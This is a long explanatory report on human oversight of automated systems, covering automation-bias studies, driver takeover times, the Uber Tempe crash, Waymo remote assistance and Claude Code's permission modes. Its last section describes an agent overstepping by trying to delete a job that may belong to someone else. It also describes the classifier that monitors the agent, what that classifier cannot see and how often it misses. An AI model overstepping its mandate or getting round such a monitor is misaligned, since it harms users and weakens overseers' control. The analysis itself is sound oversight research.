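Waiting for confidence also delays help, because the robot may not identify the goal with confidence until the person has nearly reached it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot that helps earlier by making movements useful for several possible goals, such as moving its arm toward a group of objects before identifying which one the person wants. In the user study, people finished faster and needed to give less input than with the usual blending, but their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and control. Speed alone is a poor measure of this kind of help, because someone who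 uses a robot arm to eat may reasonably accept a slower meal to keep more control over the arm.

Learned policies, programs that work out what to do from examples or practice, have removed the need to list the possible goals in advance. *To the Noise and Back* (2023), by Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, trained on examples of good control. The software adds random noise to the person's command, and the model then removes the noise, which pulls the command toward those examples. Adding more noise replaces more of the original command, so the amount of noise plays much the same role as α. This works well for correcting clumsy movements, but the model may also correct unusual movements that the person intended.

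A person's help can also train the robot. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person watches a robot practice and takes over when it is about to make a mistake. The robot learns from these corrections and from its own attempts, so the person has less to correct as training continues. After one to two and a half hours of training, the robot succeeded almost every time at precise assembly and other difficult tasks. The Carnegie Mellon robots, by contrast, learned only how fast the operator was from each intervention, so they would keep asking for the same help.

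## Experiments on how automation changes the person supervising it

The best operators at the DARPA Robotics Challenge had practiced for months and worked closely with their robots throughout a run. Someone who supervises a machine that nearly always works gets far less practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this leaves people with a job they can't do well. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, and the operator gets what remains, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over in an emergency.

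Even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators often can't check the machine's decisions either, because the plant installed it to weigh more information than a person can, and to do so faster.

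Taking over manual control is harder still. An operator who hasn't controlled the plant by hand for months will probably overcorrect, and then can't easily tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from the overcorrection. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

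Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The first generation of supervisors she described had once run their plants by hand, but their successors would not have those skills. She suggested that operators take manual control for part of every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to fix.

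Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. More recently, *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, applied the argument to office workers who monitor AI agents.

### Losing track of the task

Experiments since the 1990s have tested the part of this argument that can be studied in a short session, which is the out-of-the-loop problem, or slow recovery after a period of watching. Researchers usually explain it by a loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the participant questions.

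In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, at one of five levels from no help to full automation. When the system then failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do, and how much control they had kept made a large difference. Under automation, people still perceived the basic information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working things out and were only taking in information.

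In a larger comparison, Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people had to eliminate moving targets on a simulated radar screen. The computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. People did best when the computer carried out the actions, but when it failed, they recovered worse than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves. Situation awareness was higher when the computer chose the option, perhaps because people had more time to look around, so automation doesn't always make people less aware. Results were also worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

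People can also make mistakes while the automation is running because they trust it too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that always worked, and some also had a computer that told them when to respond. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it gave wrong advice, they usually followed it even though the gauges contradicted it. Both errors are examples of automation bias.

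### The lumberjack effect

Experiments like these were small and their results often conflicted, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them. They were testing Wickens's prediction that more automation improves routine performance but makes it harder for people to recover when the automation fails. He called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

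For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked the results, and measured how well the two orders agreed. Scores range from 1, where every step up in automation went with a better result, to −1, where every step went with a worse one. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, which only nine of the experiments measured. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average score of −0.29.

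The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared machines that only gather or analyze information with machines that also select or carry out actions. The scores were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Plausibly, people who choose the action themselves have to think about the situation, which prepares them to take over. The results support the advice to automate information gathering and analysis more freely than decisions.

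But the −0.90 is less certain than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same research group in Berlin ran both. The method also counted only whether a difference was statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effects are.

The size of the trade-off matters to a designer, because it can still be worth making. For example, if a more automated system saved an operator 10 minutes per shift but made recovery from a breakdown take five hours longer (these numbers are invented), it would save time overall if it broke down less than once in 30 shifts. Adding up minutes is the wrong way to decide if a slow recovery could kill someone.

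### Nuclear crews who didn't show the effect

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another tested air traffic controllers and found that automation had no significant effect on any of the measures. Jamieson and Skraaning thought this was too little evidence for advising the designers of real plants.

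Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, also reported an experiment of their own, which they hadn't originally planned as a test of the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant followed operating procedures with four degrees of automation, from manual to highly automated. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to work out that closing another valve would solve the problem. More automation had no significant effect on how well they did this or on their workload. Their situation awareness was higher with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it would be lower.

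Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the software that ran the procedures didn't, so the crews never had to recover from a failure of their automation.
- The awareness test asked operators afterwards which readings had been important. Knowing that a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open.
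- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment didn't measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To address the concern about having too little data, they added two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or performance.

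Because of the first objection, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the procedure software gives a wrong instruction. But it is decent evidence that automating procedures doesn't have to make expert crews worse at handling faults in the plant, which is a large part of their job. The operators' own reports are harder to dismiss than Jamieson and Skraaning suggest, since experienced people may sense a problem that didn't arise in a few scenarios.

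Some later writers, including Johnson (2025), present the trade-off as clearly established. That is reasonable for tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but the question is still open for control rooms staffed by experts.

### Switching control back and forth

If long periods of watching are the problem, one remedy is to give the task back to the person now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this form of adaptive automation in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). People did two tasks in a flight simulation by hand while automation monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, they missed most of the automation's failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who hadn't been given the task back.

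Returning the task to everyone at a set time had about the same effect as returning it only to those who had been monitoring badly. This helps designers, because a fixed schedule is much easier to build than a system that judges how attentive someone is. A fixed schedule is also close to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators have some manual control in every shift.

The thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* examined handing control back and forth between person and computer for varying lengths of time. Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both the level of automation and the share of time it was on, while people watched a gauge as a second task. The level mostly determined how well they did the main task, and low levels worked best. Intermediate levels gave people better situation awareness, but this didn't improve their performance. The share of time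 mostly affected the second task. The longer the main task was automated, the better people watched the gauge. Taking the task back therefore keeps people in practice but leaves them less attention for other tasks.

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested an AI teammate that changed its own level of autonomy from moment to moment. Fifty people played a computer game in which a person and a robot sort deliveries in an office. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up the labels for them, so they had to cooperate. Ten people played with each of five versions of the robot. Four versions had a fixed level of autonomy, from none to high, and the fifth adjusted its level. For example, it brought a label if it was confident about which color the person needed, and asked if it was unsure.

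| Robot's autonomy | Average score per eight-minute round |
|---|---|
| None | 206 |
| Low | 197 |
| Moderate | 203 |
| High | 211 |
| Adaptive | 220 |

The adaptive robot had the highest average score, but none of the differences were statistically significant, so the result is encouraging at best. The adaptive robot's nine-point lead over the high-autonomy robot is less than one standard error, even if we count each person's three rounds as independent.

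There was a clearer benefit in one part of the game, where someone had to answer the doorbell in time to accept a new delivery and people often couldn't see it ringing. Teams with the adaptive or high-autonomy robot accepted significantly more deliveries than the others, since both robots could answer the door without asking. This shows the value of letting the robot act on an urgent, easy job, but a designer could get the same benefit by giving the robot high autonomy all the time.

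Switching led to more interruptions. The adaptive robot made about 21 suggestions per round, roughly one every 23 seconds, and people accepted 42% of them. The high-autonomy robot made about five. People were especially annoyed when a robot suggested that they change what they were doing. One person was already on the way to answer the door when the robot asked them to do so.

However, the high-autonomy robot sometimes brought the wrong label without asking, which also annoyed people. They rated the adaptive robot the most intelligent of the five. In this game a wrong label wasted only a few seconds, and people easily worked around it. Asking first would be more useful in a job where mistakes are hard to undo.

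### When a person and an AI decide together

In most of these experiments, the automation did the routine work and the person dealt with its failures. Much AI instead gives advice on every case, and a person makes the final decision. The two together might do better than either alone, since each can catch the other's mistakes.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

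Across all the experiments, a person and an AI working together tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 69% of the time. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. A likely reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

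The kind of task mattered too. Losses were typical when people chose between given options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, had significantly better results than decision tasks and showed an average gain. But that gain wasn't statistically significant, and only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks.

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve its results by overruling it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person overrules it 15 times, correcting 5 errors and spoiling 10 right answers, which leaves the pair with 85 right, fewer than the AI alone. To help, the person has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI. Now suppose the AI gets 98 right. Someone who overrules it 15 times can correct at most 2 errors and will spoil at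 least 13 right answers. To help, they would have to accept nearly all of the AI's answers and still recognize the few that are wrong.

Later experiments with stronger models are consistent with these findings. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 could have scored much higher by following it more closely, but they had no training in how to use it and no obvious way of knowing that it was better.

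A better procedure helps doctors gain more from AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), by Everett and colleagues, doctors and an AI first diagnosed each case separately. The AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who worked this way averaged 82% to 85%, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first, compared with 75% for doctors using traditional resources. This was a much larger gain than in the earlier trial. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the pairs, so there was still no sign that working with a doctor improved on the AI's own diagnoses.

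Both trials used models that are now well behind the best available, so the person probably now adds even less accuracy on written cases like these. A doctor at a bedside can still examine the patient and notice things that nobody has written down, and that advantage is much more likely to last than being a better judge of the same text.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Automation fails much more often in laboratory experiments than in real use. A fault that happens once in five years is unlikely to occur naturally in an hour-long session, so experimenters usually include several failures. After the first, participants expect more. Experiments may therefore make people look better at catching failures than they would be with a machine that almost never fails. They may also make people look worse in another respect, because the failures often come at random. Experienced operators learn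 the conditions in which their equipment tends to go wrong, but participants can't do this when failures are random.

Many experiments also use unusually simple failures, in which the automation stops or gives a wrong answer. Real automation may keep working as designed while a broken sensor feeds it false readings, and the operator then has to work out which of several instruments to trust.

A one-day experiment is also too short to test Bainbridge's claim about fading skills, because skills fade over months or years. The best evidence comes from work records. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers began using AI to find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomized trial, so a change in the patients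 or the workload could explain some of the drop, but it is the kind of effect that Bainbridge predicted.

Using experts is a partial solution. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments on control room tasks with novices, then tested the findings on formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. This requires fewer expensive expert sessions, but a simulated emergency is still less frightening than a real one.

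Average accuracy can also be misleading, because most experiments on human-AI decisions count every error equally. A supervisor who spoils ten trivial decisions and prevents one disaster looks useless on that measure, even though preventing the disaster matters far more. To find out whether supervisors do prevent disasters, researchers would need experiments with rare, very serious errors and enough participants to observe how people respond to them. These would be expensive, because if one case in a thousand contains such an error, a hundred people checking a hundred cases each would meet only about ten of them in total.

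## Automated driving: handing control back to a driver or asking a remote helper

Rare, serious failures are hard to study in a laboratory, but they happen on public roads. Someone may supervise a car for months without trouble and then have a few seconds to prevent a crash. Whether that person is ready depends partly on what the car's designers have left them to do.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts cars into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). SAE is an engineering standards body, and most carmakers and regulators use its levels. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, but they differ in who has to watch the road and who has to respond when the system reaches its limit.

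| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds at the system's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The driver, when the car asks |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car, by coming to a safe stop if necessary |

A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed in a freeway traffic jam, but the driver has to be ready to take control at any time (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*). In a Level 3 car, drivers can watch a film until the car signals them to take over. SAE's term for this kind of driver is "fallback-ready user" (Simmons Wavelength, *Level of Driving Automation*). A Level 4 car has to cope "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately" (Just Auto, *SAE levels of driving automation*), though it may do so only in certain places or weather.

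The automation level describes the driver's job and is a poor measure of how well the car drives. The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road even if the car has gone a year without a mistake.

### How long a driver needs

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a warning, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. A car going 120 kilometers per hour travels about 91 meters in that time.

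Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, or 44 meters of travel. Looking at something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds, so having to put the device down seems to cause much of the delay. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance* also found slower takeovers after tasks that occupied the hands and after tasks that blocked the view of the road.

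Practice also helped. People were a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. A driver who hasn't had to take over for months won't have that advantage.

The effect of traffic is less clear. In the few experiments that Zhang and colleagues could compare, traffic slowed takeovers by about half a second. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, instead linked heavier traffic to faster takeovers.

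Drivers took over much faster in urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.03 in moderately urgent ones and 3.95 when there was little danger. The slowest result, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so these figures partly measure how quickly they thought they had to act. It would be dangerous to give drivers only three seconds' warning on the grounds that urgent takeovers average 2.25 seconds.

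The mistake is dangerous because takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. A driver who swerves without checking the next lane can therefore record a short takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that short warnings tend to produce quick takeovers followed by poor driving, partly because people overreact. In one experiment they cite, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds when given five seconds' warning and in 2.89 seconds when given seven, but the researchers still recommended a warning of at least seven seconds.

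Other experiments in the review led to recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. At 120 kilometers per hour, a 15-second warning means the car has to detect a limit half a kilometer ahead. This is possible when the limit is the end of a mapped area, but not when a mattress falls off the truck in front.

Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long the particular driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the recommended warning time was about six seconds longer than the average takeover time.

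The prediction would have to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to begin responding, with a standard deviation of 1.84, so some of them probably needed more than six seconds. The average was 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, but those drivers were probably testers who expected trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would respond.

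The first Level 3 cars, from Honda in 2021 and Mercedes-Benz in 2022, drove themselves only in slow highway traffic, where a car travels much less far in the few seconds a driver needs to take over. The general design problem was still unsolved in 2026. Liang and colleagues found no agreed takeover time that would suit all situations, and no standard way to judge whether a takeover had gone well. A car at highway speed can't delay steering through the next bend until its driver responds, whereas the office agent Friday could postpone a meeting when its user didn't answer.

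### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents.

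Uber had designed the system to drive an entire mapped route by itself. But it was still experimental, so an operator sat behind the wheel and had to watch the road constantly, in practice doing the job of a Level 2 driver.

The car was traveling at about 71 kilometers per hour. Its sensors included radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Where the operator was looking |
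|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 | Changed the classification to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Down |
| 1.5 | Changed it to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Down |
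| 1.2 | Changed it to "bicycle", directly in the car's path, and held back braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded a warning and began a plan to slow down gradually | At the road |

The software detected her early enough, but each time it changed her classification it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although they trained operators to look out for them.

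Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a hazard required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, if braking within its limits could no longer prevent the crash, the software didn't brake hard just to reduce the impact. When the warning sounded, the car was less than four meters from the woman. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 63 kilometers per hour, and braked only after the impact.

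Records showed that the operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the drive. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put the phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Urgent takeovers in the experiments took 2.25 seconds on average, so an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but with little time to spare.

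The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Uber's poor management of safety. Several of Uber's decisions had removed other chances to prevent the crash:

- Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 kilometers per hour in the other three.
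- In autumn 2017 Uber went from two operators per car to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record events, and using one operator let the company run more cars.
- A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash.

The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to the out-of-the-loop problem. That is a little generous, since streaming a show at work is also a choice. But Uber could have predicted that someone would make that choice, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months up to February 2018. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times, so she had little reason to expect anything unusual.

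When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was testing at no more than 40 kilometers per hour. Uber could have used a second operator and regular video checks before the crash too.

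### Asking for advice instead of handing over the wheel

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so its designers need another way to use human judgment. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the car keeps control and asks a person elsewhere for advice. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes the "fleet response" agents who answer these requests. Other robotaxi companies use remote staff, to varying degrees, to monitor or control their vehicles.

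When a Waymo reaches an intersection where the traffic light has gone dark, it by default treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. If uncertainty remains, the car sends a remote agent a request for confirmation and waits. The agent views the scene through the car's cameras and answers, and the car then drives itself across. It still has to brake for a cyclist who appears after the agent has replied.

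Asking a remote helper avoids the worst problem of Level 3, because the helper is already at work and paying attention, and doesn't have to grab a steering wheel within seconds. One helper can also assist many cars in turn. But a car takes up space on the road while it waits for an answer.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but that requests for confirmation rose sharply and created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the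 service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo doesn't say how many cars stalled or for how long, so the 7,000 successful crossings are hard to put in proportion.

### Why a small team can suddenly be far too small

A shared team of helpers works well if cars need help at different times. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 cars on the road and five helpers. Each car asks for help once every ten hours of driving, and each request takes a helper one minute. The cars send 100 requests an hour, and the helpers can answer 300. If the requests are independent, more than five will arrive in the same minute less than 1% of the time, so cars rarely wait long.

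Now the power fails, and each car needs help once every 20 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 3,000 requests an hour, ten times as many as the helpers can answer. A waiting car doesn't send new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then most of the fleet is in it. The helpers release five cars a minute, and each drives for 20 minutes before needing help again, so only about 100 cars are moving at any moment. The other 900 are waiting, for an average of three hours.

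The number of cars that remote helpers can support depends on how long each car drives between requests and how long each answer takes, as with one operator supervising several robots. These five helpers could support 3,000 cars on an ordinary day but only 100 during the power cut, even though they answer each request just as fast.

Hiring enough helpers for the worst day would be expensive. The company would need at least 50 to keep all 1,000 cars moving, and on a normal day fewer than two would be busy at a time.

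Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and it promised to improve its emergency procedures. In the invented example, five helpers could support 1,500 cars even during a power cut if each car asked for help only once every five hours.

The drawback is that people then check fewer crossings on a day when the streets are unusually confusing. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment. Dropping most of them loses very little if agents nearly always approved what the car was going to do anyway, but it could be dangerous if they often corrected the car. Waymo's account doesn't give the share of requests in which an agent overruled the car, which would help to settle this.

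One answer could also serve many cars. A person could confirm once that a whole district has lost power, and agents could then concentrate on intersections with some further difficulty, such as a police officer directing traffic. The order of the answers matters too. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Helping the second car in a line achieves nothing until someone has helped the first, so software that treats every car as a separate case will have trouble clearing this kind of jam.

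It also complicates the idea of a safe stop. Arizona's rules, which the NTSB quotes, give a complete stop as an example of how a driverless car can reach a reasonably safe state after a failure. That is usually true of one car, but dozens of cars stopped on streets without working traffic lights could hold up an ambulance.

Advice can't fix every shared failure either. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic during the holiday. A remote agent can't recharge a car, so someone has to go and get it. When heavy rain was coming in November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet and then paused its Bay Area service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). At least two cars still got stuck, but taking cars off the road early limits how many can need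 help at once.

All of this assumes that a car recognizes when it needs help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, and the company paused freeway driving nationwide. It also recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people were directing traffic. Hogan says in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. If its software mistook the police cars for ordinary slow traffic, nothing would have prompted it to request help, and having a remote helper available would have made no difference.

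## Claude Code: approving each action, approving the plan, or interrupting

Waymo's cars request confirmation from a remote human agent only when their software is uncertain. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to request its user's approval before nearly every command, including many that were obviously harmless. After enough of these requests, people stop reading them closely, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these requests with an automatic check by default for individual and team subscribers. The company has published data on how people supervise Claude Code, covering far more people than the studies of rovers, robots or office agents. But it was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

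### The controls

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice, and to fix the problem. The agent has to read the payment code, change it, run tests and perhaps correct the wrong charges in the shop's database. Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, describes six modes that determine how much of this the agent can do without asking.

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking the user |
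|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also create, change and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Read and explore the code, but not edit it until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Most things that pass a check by a second model |
| Don't ask | Only what Manual mode permits and what the user has allowed in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check |

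In Manual mode, Claude asks the programmer to approve each edit and command. In plan mode, Claude studies the code and writes a plan. For example, it might plan to stop the shop from submitting an order twice, add a test, and delete the duplicate charges from the database. The programmer can approve the plan, rewrite it in a text editor, or send it back with comments. Once the programmer approves it, planning ends and they choose whether to review each edit or leave the edits to the automatic check.

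Besides choosing a mode, the programmer can interrupt Claude while it is working, to correct or stop it. Standing permissions tell the program in advance whether to allow, ask about or refuse a type of action. For example, one rule could allow the command that runs the tests, and another could forbid any command that touches the live database. A rule that forbids an action applies in every mode.

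Users can also tell Claude not to do something. The automatic check takes such instructions into account, but they can get lost when the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a standing rule for anything Claude must never do.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) puts Claude Code at levels 1 to 4 of the five agent levels, depending on the mode.

### Automatic mode, and when it returns control

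In automatic mode, the program first applies the user's standing rules, except those broad enough to let Claude run any code. It then lets Claude read files and edit most files in the project folder. It sends most other actions to the classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each one.

The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the designers left the explanations out so that Claude couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. This makes the check more independent than Claude's review of its own draft route for the Perseverance rover. But the classifier is normally a Claude model too, so the two may miss some of the same problems.

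Anthropic designed the check mainly for cases where Claude tries to help but goes too far. In one example based on the company's incident records, a user asked Claude to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. Claude picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The classifier should block this because the user never said which job to cancel.

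The check has two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and the classifier then reasons about the flagged actions more carefully. In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also let more bad actions through, and the full check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far.

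When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, automatic mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Automatic mode resumes once the user approves the action.

Unrelated mistakes by the classifier would rarely trigger this rule. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and each mistake is independent, the chance that it will block any particular three in a row is about 1 in 16 million, and it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks. But the mistakes often have a common cause. If the classifier doesn't recognize one of the company's servers, it will probably block every attempt to use it. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks this kind of information. It therefore makes sense to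 involve the user after three blocks in a row, because the user can say whose server it is.

If Claude is running unattended and nobody is available to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with the rest of the work. Commands that would delete something essential, such as the user's home folder, have a separate safeguard. In a terminal window, the program asks the user and refuses the command if two minutes pass without an answer. The office agent Friday made the decision itself when nobody answered, but refusing is a better default here because deleting a folder can nearly always wait.

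### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The typical turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns took over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025.

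Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Someone who approves actions one at a time can stop Claude by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. And the averages may combine users who approve everything and look away with others who interrupt constantly.

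The reasons for interrupting also suggest that people do it mostly to steer. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to prevent damage, although some corrections may have done so. Interrupting works well when an agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a database table can finish running before anyone has read it.

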